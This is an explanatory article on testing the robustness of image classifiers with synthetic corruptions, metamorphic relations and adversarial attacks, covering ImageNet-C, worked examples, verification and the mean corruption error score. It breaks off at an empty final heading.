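# Testing the robustness of machine-learning models with synthetic corruptions, metamorphic relations and adversarial attacks

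## What a local robustness test measures

Testing a machine-learning model's robustness means changing the model's inputs in a controlled way and recording whether its outputs remain correct. Developers usually judge a trained classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test inputs that it classifies correctly. Clean accuracy covers only inputs from the same source as the training data, so a model can score well and still misclassify a photograph altered by fog, sensor noise or a deliberately chosen pattern of tiny pixel changes.

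Testers produce such changes in three main ways. Synthetic corruptions, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog, come from a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model. Metamorphic relations, an idea from software testing, are rules for what should happen to the output when the input changes in a given way. Adversarial attacks are algorithms that search the allowed changes for one that makes the model fail. Different fields have favoured different methods. Speech researchers worked mainly on street noise and background chatter. In image recognition, adversarial attacks drew so much attention that, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, authors often used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably.

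### The parts of a test

Whatever the method, a test has five parts: a trained model, a test input, a set of allowed perturbations, an expected answer and a score. A perturbation is any change that the tester makes to the input. Without a specified set of perturbations, the test has nothing definite to measure. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) count a model as robust if input changes from a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. They would permit far less degradation in clinical decision support than in a spam filter. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input changes and the acceptable loss of accuracy.

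The expected answer usually depends on label preservation, the assumption that the correct answer is the same before and after the perturbation. A slightly grainy photograph of a car still shows a car, but enough blur makes the car unrecognisable. A tester who keeps the original label will then count a sensible answer as an error.

The test is local because it covers only particular inputs and the variations that the allowed perturbations can produce from them. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the example of a picture that a model should still label as a car at every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Passing that test gives no direct information about a rotation of 40 degrees or about a different car. An input can count as "near" the original even if it looks quite different. Heavy simulated fog may change every pixel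 a good deal, but each foggy image still derives from one known photograph.

A model f is locally robust at an input x, within radius ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ at a distance of at most ε from x. No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches, and a point close enough to that surface has a neighbour within ε that gets a different answer. Wang and colleagues credit this argument to Leino and co-workers, who respond by letting the classifier abstain near the boundary.

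There is less agreement on what global robustness means. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it over a whole rectangular region of the input space rather than around one reference input. Wang and colleagues also class benchmark accuracy as a global metric, which is slightly misleading. A benchmark score summarises a model in one number, but it averages over the neighbourhoods of the benchmark's inputs and doesn't directly measure robustness in the space between them.

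### Average accuracy, stability and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich separate three quantities that people easily run together. In all of them f is the classifier, and (x, y) is an input with its correct label, drawn from a distribution D. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

where C is a set of corruptions. The formula reads from the inside out: apply one corruption c to every test input, record the share that the model still classifies correctly, then average over the corruptions. In principle the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies are uncertain, and Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, take the straightforward course of averaging accuracy over all the corruption sets. The choice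 of corruptions then does the weighting. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted photographs, fog carries the same weight as JPEG compression, whatever the climate in which someone will use the model.

The next quantity, which they call perturbation robustness, concerns the stability of predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(g(x))=f(x)\big)\,\big]$$

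Here G is a set of small perturbations that, like corruptions, are chosen without reference to the model. The tester no longer uses the correct label y, and instead compares the model's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original. This measures stability, which is useful, but not accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score.

This comparison is also the simplest kind of metamorphic test. The original is the source input, the changed version is the follow-up input, and the metamorphic relation is that the two outputs must be equal. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that labels the sentiment of sentences. Replacing a word with a synonym that preserves the sentiment should not change the label. If it does, the tester has found a likely fault without needing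 to know which label, if either, was right. Testers can thus work around the oracle problem, the difficulty of supplying a correct answer for every test input. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) describes the same check for models that process program code, using rewrites that preserve the code's meaning.

Usage varies between papers. *TestifAI* (2026) also treats perturbations as metamorphic relations, but its score is the fraction of inputs on which the model remains *correct*, which requires labels. Averaging this score over a suite of perturbations gives something very close to corruption robustness.

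Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The change δ is added to the input, and b is the perturbation budget, more often written ε: the largest change that an attack may use. Taken literally, this formula describes a single δ applied to every input, because the minimum stands outside the probability. Attackers in practice usually choose a fresh δ for each input, and the corresponding quantity is

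$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Testers usually cannot compute a large network's true worst-case accuracy, so they report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Every error an attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so robust accuracy on a given test set is never lower than the true worst-case accuracy and may be much higher.

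A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still make a model's predictions more stable under common perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing substantially improved stability under such perturbations, even though other researchers had already bypassed it with attacks.

### Norms and access

The subscript p in these formulas stands for the norm, the rule for measuring how large a change is. Two norms dominate:

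$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.01, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.01. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker with an L2 budget can change many pixels slightly or one pixel a lot. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L2 length of 1.0, the same as turning one pixel from black to white.

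Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tied the L-infinity budget to the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A budget means little without its norm, since a defence built for one norm may fail under another. Norms are unsuitable for some perturbations. A small rotation, for example, can change many pixel values but be barely noticeable to a viewer, so testers state the angle instead.

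Tests also differ in what the tester can see of the model. With white-box access, the tester has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how the output responds to each input value. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the winning label. Corruption tests and metamorphic tests work with black-box access. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Hosseini and colleagues, who made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, random specks of the kind that bit errors can cause. An attacker gains much more from white-box access.

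### One classifier under three tests

An example classifier takes grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the image "car" if this score is above zero. Half of the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. One photograph of a car scores 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly with some margin. Each test may change each pixel by 0.01, and every pixel is far enough from pure black and white to allow this.

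The corruption test adds noise by moving every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random. Each pixel shifts the score up or down by 0.0001, and the 10,000 shifts mostly cancel. Their typical total is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. To change the answer, the noise would have to produce a total shift fifty times that size, which has a probability below one in 10⁵⁰⁰.

The metamorphic test uses the relation that slightly brightening the whole image should not change the label. The test adds 0.01 to every pixel. The 5,000 positive weights raise the score by 0.5 in total and the 5,000 negative weights lower it by 0.5, so the score does not change.

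The attack darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. All 10,000 shifts now lower the score, by a total of 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. The score drops to −0.5, so the classifier no longer outputs "car".

| Change to the image | L-infinity size | L2 size | Shift in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.01 | 1.0 | about 0.01 either way | about 0.5 | car |
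| Uniform brightening | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | car |
| Worst choice of signs | 0.01 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | not car |

These changes are all the same size under either norm and differ only in direction. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst change within an L-infinity budget ε shifts a linear score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε, which is why models that take high-dimensional data such as images are so vulnerable to attack.

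An attacker with white-box access can read the right signs from the weights. One with black-box access to the score can find them by nudging one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 queries, including one for the unchanged image. This method fails if the model returns only the label, because a single nudge moves the score by 0.0001, too little to change the label.

The example uses convenient numbers, and the balance of positive and negative weights matters. If all 10,000 weights had been positive, plain darkening would have been the worst possible change, and a dim photograph would have had the same effect as an attack. Random noise, however, is reliably mild for linear models. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for affine classifiers, which compute a weighted sum plus a constant as here, the random noise needed to reach the decision boundary is larger than the smallest adversarial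 change by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs the factor is 100, the same as the ratio of 1.0 to 0.01 above. If the attacker can only search a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the change needed is about 10 times the smallest unrestricted one, which may still be too small for a person to notice. An earlier calculation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to adversarial changes.

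Trained models show the same gap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% after the worst change within an L-infinity budget of 0.25. That budget is large, though they note that people can still read such digits easily. They also trained a neural network on images with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by a fixed amount. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, against 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Deep networks are not linear, so the εmn rule does not give their exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that these networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason, and the attack results are the evidence for this.

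### Finding a failure and proving there is none

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input within the given budget, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust. The car classifier could pass a million random-noise tests and still fail on an untested image within the same budget. Random sampling can, however, limit how high the error rate is likely to be. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 independent noisy versions of an image, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on that image under that noise is below about 0.1%.

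Formal verification tries to prove the stronger claim. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines verification as proving that no input within distance ε of the original changes the model's output. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. To get a proof, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over its rivals across all the allowed changes. If that bound is positive, no allowed change can alter the answer. For the car classifier, the lowest score within an L-infinity budget ε is 0.5 − 100ε. At ε = 0.004 this equals 0.1, which proves robustness. Failures become possible at ε = 0.005.

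Attacks thus give an upper bound on the smallest damaging budget, and verification gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the upper bound, describing it as a radius beyond which every perturbation makes the model fail. The car classifier is a counterexample, because a random-sign perturbation of size 0.01, twice the critical budget, does not change its answer.

Verification takes a lot of computation, and its guarantees are narrow. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers take time that grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose so much precision on deep networks that they can prove little. The paper also notes that designers seldom care about the surroundings of a single input. A proof may also cover only part of a system. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*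 (2025) applies the Marabou tool to two neural networks that classify anomalies from histograms, but the proof leaves out the data processing that produces the histograms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the gap between the theoretical network that a verifier analyzes and the deployed network, which computes with rounded floating-point numbers. Testing is therefore usually the practical option for large models and for changes, such as fog, that no simple norm describes, although failing to find an error does not prove that none exists.

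Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not prescribe a method. Under an amending EU regulation in force since July 2026, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product laws in Annex I.

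## Building a test set of corrupted inputs

Corruption robustness is an average over a set of corruptions that someone has to choose. Early studies of image classifiers each chose their own set, often noise or blur at strengths the researchers picked, so their results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that researchers would all test on the same images and could not report only the corruptions on which their method did well. Many later benchmarks reuse its corruptions or its five-level severity scale.

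### The contents of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. They applied 15 types of corruption to the set, each at five severity levels. This produced 75 corrupted versions, or 3.75 million images, and every image keeps its original label.

| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra type for development |
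|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light arriving in discrete particles. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, and spatter imitates drops of rain or mud on the lens.

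The four extra types let developers compare versions of a model without using the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on those 15, and to declare it if they do, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. The separation is imperfect because Gaussian blur, one of the extra types, looks a lot like defocus blur, one of the test corruptions, so tuning a model on one is likely to improve it on the other.

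The test set needs many types of corruption because a fix for one can make a model worse on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each image through a denoising program before passing it to ResNet-50, a standard network. The network's mean corruption error, which is measured relative to the errors of an older network, rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program removed fine detail from images without noise, which cancelled the gain on noisy ones. On a benchmark of only noisy images, the same method could have appeared to be an improvement.

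### Four corruptions step by step

In the formulas below, the brightness x of a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light. For every pixel and colour channel, the program draws a random number n from a standard normal distribution and computes

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma n)$$

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The severity level fixes σ, the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 0.1, about two thirds of the random shifts are smaller than 0.1. Clipping makes the real change somewhat smaller than σ suggests, above all in very dark or very bright areas.

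Defocus blur imitates a lens that spreads each point of light into a disk. The program replaces every pixel p with the average of the pixels around it:

$$x'(p)=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{k\in D_r}x(p+k)$$

Here D_r is the set of offsets inside a disk of radius r. The severity level determines r, and the calculation involves no randomness. A disk of radius 3 covers 29 pixels, so a single white pixel on a black background becomes a disk with a brightness of 1/29.

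Fog needs a cloud pattern, and ImageNet-C uses the diamond-square algorithm to make one. The algorithm fills a square grid from coarse to fine:

1. Give the four corners starting values.
2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each edge to the average of its nearest filled neighbours plus a random offset.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the range of the random offsets, and repeat until every pixel has a value.

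The early, large offsets produce broad banks of fog, and the later, small ones add wisps. The program rescales this pattern to a map F between 0 and 1 and mixes it with the image:

$$x'=(x+tF)\cdot\frac{m}{m+t}$$

where m is the brightest value in the original image and t is the strength of the fog. The second setting is the rate at which the offsets shrink, which controls how smooth the clouds are. With t = 1.5, m = 1 and F = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.66. The difference between them falls from 0.8 to 0.32, so fog removes contrast as well as adding a pattern.

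JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the weight of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. With a step of 80, it is stored as 0, and the pattern is lost from the block. The severity level determines the quality setting, and lower quality means larger steps, especially for fine patterns.

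*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such corruptions move an image from the original, using ImageNet-C's functions on photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. The pixel changes below are approximate root-mean-square changes, converted from the paper's average signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS measures visual difference using a trained network's internal responses, with higher values meaning a larger difference. The last column comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests of AlexNet, an older network with a 43.5% error rate on clean ImageNet images.

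| Corruption | Pixel change, level 1 to level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 to level 5 | AlexNet error, average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 to 0.66 | 88.6% |
| Defocus blur | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 82.0% |
| Fog | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 81.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 60.7% |

The two measures of strength rank some corruptions differently. The mildest fog changes pixels more than three times as much as the harshest JPEG compression, but its LPIPS value is half as high. Neither measure reliably predicts how hard a corruption is for a classifier. Brightening changes pixels more than Gaussian noise does at every level, yet AlexNet's error averages 56.5% on brightened images and 88.6% on noisy ones.

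### ImageNet-P and its sequences

ImageNet-P tests stability rather than correctness. Each validation image becomes the first frame of a sequence of more than 30 frames, and the model should give the same answer throughout. Hendrycks and Dietterich used ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. They used fewer than in ImageNet-C because the sequences are long.

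For eight of them, each frame is a slight alteration of the one before. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. Noise has no such natural progression, so every later frame in a noise sequence is the clean image with a fresh draw of faint noise. The tester compares these frames with the clean one and compares frames of the other types with their predecessor. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is the share of comparisons in which the predicted label changes:

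$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

For noise sequences, the clean frame takes the place of the previous frame in the formula.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, so its prediction changed nearly five times on average over 30 steps as the object grew or shrank slightly. Flip probability is much more sensitive to flickering predictions than to lasting mistakes, because a model that switches once from the right label to a wrong one and stays there has only one flip in 30 steps.

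### Who sets the severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose ImageNet-C's severity levels themselves, describing the range as "negligible to pulverizing", but gave no rule for spacing the levels or for matching one corruption with another. Researchers who study image quality usually set levels by what viewers notice, so that each step looks like a similar loss of quality. The same level can therefore represent very different amounts of distortion. At level 3, Becker and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance of 0.40 for ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur and 0.16 for the Gaussian blur in ARNIQA, a system for judging image quality. ARNIQA's level 1 left the image essentially unchanged.

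Some of their other measurements of the ARNIQA functions look wrong, probably because the software called the functions incorrectly. They show impulse noise having no measurable effect at any level, and the mildest JPEG compression damaging the image more than ImageNet-C's harshest Gaussian noise. The blur figures rise smoothly and look sound, and the argument against comparing level numbers does not depend on the suspect figures.

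A higher severity level does not always distort an image more, even within one corruption. In the ImageNet-C family, the elastic transformation distorted COCO images more at level 2 than at level 5 on all three of Becker and colleagues' measures. Increasing the saturation had a smaller effect at level 3 than at level 1. A bump in a graph of accuracy against severity can therefore come from the test rather than from the model.

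Becker and colleagues' software can instead choose the native level closest to a target strength. This makes levels more comparable, but only on the chosen measure, and the fog and JPEG figures show how much the result depends on which measure is used.

### Random draws, image size and file format

When a corruption has a random element, ImageNet-C varies it from image to image, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. If all the images shared one pattern, a model's score would depend partly on how well it handled that pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the corrupted images, so every model is tested on the same ones. A tester who generates new corruptions needs to fix the random seed to make the comparison equally fair.

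Many corruption settings are in pixels, so their effect depends on image size. A blur with a radius of 3 pixels barely affects a large photograph but can erase the object in a thumbnail. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide separate versions for several image sizes, including CIFAR-10-C for the small images in CIFAR-10. Scores from different versions are not interchangeable, even when the corruption and level have the same names.

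The file format adds a further corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so images in the Gaussian noise set also have slight compression damage. Compression mainly discards fine detail, and much of the noise is fine detail, so a tester who applies the noise in memory without saving the image as a JPEG is running a slightly different test.

### Calibrating against real photographs

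A benchmark for a specific task can base its severity levels on the conditions of that task. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) does this for models that count people in photographs. It applies 23 corruptions at three levels (Light, Moderate and High) to 2,432 test images from four datasets, and runs 26 models on the corrupted images.

Where a corruption corresponds to a camera or video encoder setting, they defined its levels in that setting's units, such as an exposure multiplier for low light. For effects that depend on how large people appear, they scaled the corruption to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. High motion blur is a quarter of that distance, or 4.3 pixels in a typical image from one dataset and 8.7 in another. They also reviewed corrupted training images to check that the people who remained in the labels were still visible.

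Hasan and Peng calibrated their synthetic rain and snow against real photographs from JHU-Crowd++, one of their datasets, whose images are labelled by weather. They compared its rainy and snowy training images with clear ones and kept the statistics that distinguished them, which were contrast and saturation for rain and brightness and saturation for snow. They then required every level of synthetic rain or snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on those statistics. This rules out weather that is implausibly strong or weak overall, but it doesn't check the shape of the raindrops, so a plain grey filter could have the right contrast and saturation without looking like rain. Hasan and Peng acknowledge that the calibration doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in real weather.

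Noise levels can differ widely between benchmarks. The crowd-counting benchmark's High setting for Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05, is weaker than ImageNet-C's level 1. Noise still raised the average counting error by 81.5% across the three levels, perhaps because a distant head covers only a few pixels.

The choice of levels also affects which corruption looks most dangerous. Blur in the distant part of the scene had the largest effect, raising the average error by 98.75%, but that figure combines increases of about 18% at the Light setting and 182% at High. A benchmark limited to Light would have made this blur look like a modest problem.

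Hasan and Peng also checked whether their corruptions were redundant. Two corruptions that hurt the same models to the same relative extent add little separate information about which model to choose. For each corruption, they recorded how much the error rose for each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset. They then computed the rank correlation between each pair of corruptions, where a value of 1 means that both put the 104 combinations in the same order. Only one of the 253 pairs, lens flare and haze, exceeded 0.90, with a correlation of 0.944. Another seven lay between 0.80 and 0.90.

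All 23 corruptions stayed in the test set, on the grounds that haze and lens flare arise in different places and need different remedies. Keeping both makes sense for diagnosis, but including two nearly equivalent tests in an overall average penalizes a model twice if it performs poorly on washed-out images.

### Sorting corruptions by physical cause

ImageNet-C's four groups mix causes with appearances. "Weather" is a cause and "blur" is an appearance, while brightness sits in the weather group because daylight varies. Becker and colleagues classify each corruption on two separate scales. The first is the stage at which it arises:

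- the environment, such as fog between the camera and the scene
- the lens and sensor, such as defocus or electronic noise
- the processing of the image, such as compression or a wrong colour balance
- the transfer of data through the system, such as a faulty cable or memory error

The second scale is the main visible effect, such as noise, blur, colour change or obstruction. Combining the two scales gives twelve groups. "Causal" here refers only to where a corruption comes from, not to causal inference about models.

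Separating corruptions by cause is important when they look alike, because a model that handles one may fail on another. Defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur, but they vary with different conditions. Defocus depends on the aperture and the distance to the object, while motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open. Software smoothing is often uniform across the image.

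The scheme also shows what ImageNet-C leaves out. Its 15 test corruptions fall into eight of the twelve groups. Colour changes appear only as saturation, one of the corruptions set aside for development. Obstructed lenses, faults in data transfer and effects that unfold over time, such as flicker, are missing. Becker and colleagues included 16 camera and system failures from earlier work when they tested object detectors, and found abrupt failures that the usual synthetic corruptions do not reproduce well.

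Their experiments do not establish whether corruptions with a common cause also produce similar errors in models. Hasan and Peng's correlations offer some evidence, because their six families of corruptions mostly follow the same path from scene to stored file. The median correlation was 0.659 between corruptions in the same family and 0.506 between those in different families, so a shared cause has some predictive value. But the strongest correlation was between haze, which arises in the environment, and lens flare, which arises in the lens. Both wash out the image, which suggests that a corruption's appearance affects a model's errors at least as much as its origin does.

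### Object detection, depth and parts of an image

In object detection, a model must locate objects as well as name them. Becker and colleagues trace several adaptations of ImageNet-C to this task, more than one of which is called COCO-C. Michaelis and co-workers applied every corruption at every level to every image and adapted the code to images of different sizes. They also made corrupted versions of the PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes datasets. Oksuz and co-workers gave each image just one corruption at one level. With 19 corruptions, five levels and COCO's 5,000 validation images, the first design yields 475,000 test images and the second yields 5,000, or about 53 for each combination of corruption and level. The smaller set takes much less compute to run, but it gives a noisy estimate for any single corruption.

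Labels need more care in tasks such as object detection and counting, because a corruption can change the correct answer. An elastic transformation can shift an object without moving its labelled box, so a detector scores worse for finding the object's new position. Hasan and Peng adjusted the labels for the seven of their corruptions that hide, crop or move people, and left anyone no longer visible out of the correct count.

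ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat picture. Real fog thickens with distance, and real defocus depends on how far each object is from the plane of focus. 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20 corruptions by Kar and co-workers, takes the geometry of the scene into account. For haze, Hasan and Peng use Koschmieder's law, a standard model of how air scatters light:

$$x'=x\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

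Here d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the haze, and A is the brightness of the haze. A pixel keeps 90% of its original light at βd = 0.1 and 14% at βd = 2. Distant objects therefore fade while nearby ones stay clear, an effect that flat fog cannot reproduce. This method requires a depth for every pixel, which most photographs don't include.

A corruption may also affect only part of the view, as when sunlight strikes one side of a windscreen. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, tested this for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road or car to every pixel. They divide the image into square patches and select each one at random with probability r. A mask M has the value 1 inside the selected patches and 0 elsewhere, and the test image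 is

$$x'=c(x)\cdot M+x\cdot(1-M)$$

where c is any corruption from ImageNet-C. They then compute accuracy separately inside and outside the corrupted patches. The first figure shows whether a model can use clean surroundings to interpret a damaged area, and the second shows whether the damage spreads to pixels that nobody touched.

They ran 14 models on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with patches of 256 by 256 pixels and r = 0.5. The corruptions were snow, brightness and Gaussian noise, and the results are averages over five runs with the same random seeds for every model. At high severity, the corruption also caused many errors in the clean patches. SegFormer, a transformer, limited this spread much better than the convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Inside the corrupted patches, SegFormer had a clear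 advantage under noise, but no model was consistently best under snow or changed brightness. Under localised adversarial attacks, the transformers were more vulnerable than the convolutional networks.

The patches have straight edges, unlike glare or dirt, and some of the errors may come from those artificial borders.

### Combined perturbations

A lane detector may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when they occur together, and testing each one alone cannot reveal this. Combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. *TestifAI*, which presents a testing framework of the same name, gives an example with three perturbations (scale, contrast and blur). Each has five severity levels plus a zero setting, which makes 6³ = 216 combinations. One of these leaves the image unchanged, 15 use a single perturbation, 75 use two and 125 use all three.

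Counting different orders of application separately raises the total to 916. The order often matters, because blurring an image smooths away noise that would remain if it were added after the blur. A tester who wants realistic images can follow Becker and colleagues' stages, in which fog comes before the lens, the lens before the sensor, and the sensor before compression, and ignore most other orders.

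If perturbations acted independently, testing each one alone would be enough to predict a model's accuracy under combinations. For example, a model that is right on 90% of images under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under the first two together and 50.4% under all three. TestifAI can compare such predictions with real tests of pairs, using a chi-squared test to judge whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

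The product rule is unreliable when the model already makes errors on clean images. If clean accuracy is 90% and two perturbations do no harm, accuracy stays at 90% under each one and under both together, but the rule predicts 81% for the pair. A gap between predicted and measured accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the perturbations interact.

TestifAI runs the tests with one or two perturbations and trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the results for larger combinations, so it does not depend on the product rule. In the example, it would run 90 tests and predict the other 125, or 58% of the total. On four image tasks and one language task, its aggregate error in estimating robustness to three or four perturbations was below 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer model runs.

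That saving is large, but an aggregate error can hide a large error on one combination. The forest's training data never includes three perturbations at once, so it contains no direct evidence of a failure that appears only when all three are present.

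## Turning error rates into a robustness score

Running a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity level. Testers also record the error rate on clean images. To rank models, they have to condense these figures into one or two numbers. Several reasonable scores exist, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score each corruption against AlexNet, the older network. If E is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity level s, the corruption error is

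$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

The error rates below are invented. They show two models and a baseline on a single corruption.

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
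|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 28 | 35 | 45 | 62 | 80 | 250 |
| Model B | 43 | 45 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 250 |
| Baseline | 44 | 60 | 70 | 82 | 92 | 96 | 400 |

Model A's corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5%. Model B gets the same score, although it is much worse than A under mild corruption and much better under severe corruption.

### Why AlexNet, and what it does to the weights

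Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. They say any baseline would work, even one with a 100% error rate, which would make the mCE the plain average error.

However, the choice of baseline changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's error averages 56.5% on brightened images and 92.3% on images with impulse noise. If a new model makes one percentage point fewer errors on brightened images, its mCE falls by 1/(15 × 0.565) = 0.12 points. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers it by 0.07 points. Brightness therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as impulse noise because AlexNet, a network from 2012, made fewer errors on brightened images.

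This weighting makes little difference for the networks in the 2019 paper. Multiplying their published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates recovers their plain average errors: 78.9% for AlexNet, about 70% for VGG-19 (a plain stack of 19 layers), 67% for ResNet-18 and 61% for ResNet-50. Ranking them by mCE gives the same order. The weights could matter more for a method that mainly helps with one or two of the easier corruptions.

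Later papers usually treat AlexNet's errors as fixed constants. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) reuses the 2019 values, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them to six decimal places. But *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and it takes its constants from another paper to match its version of the data. It also reports the plain average error beside the mCE, so readers can compare models without using the constants.

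### Relative mCE and flip rate

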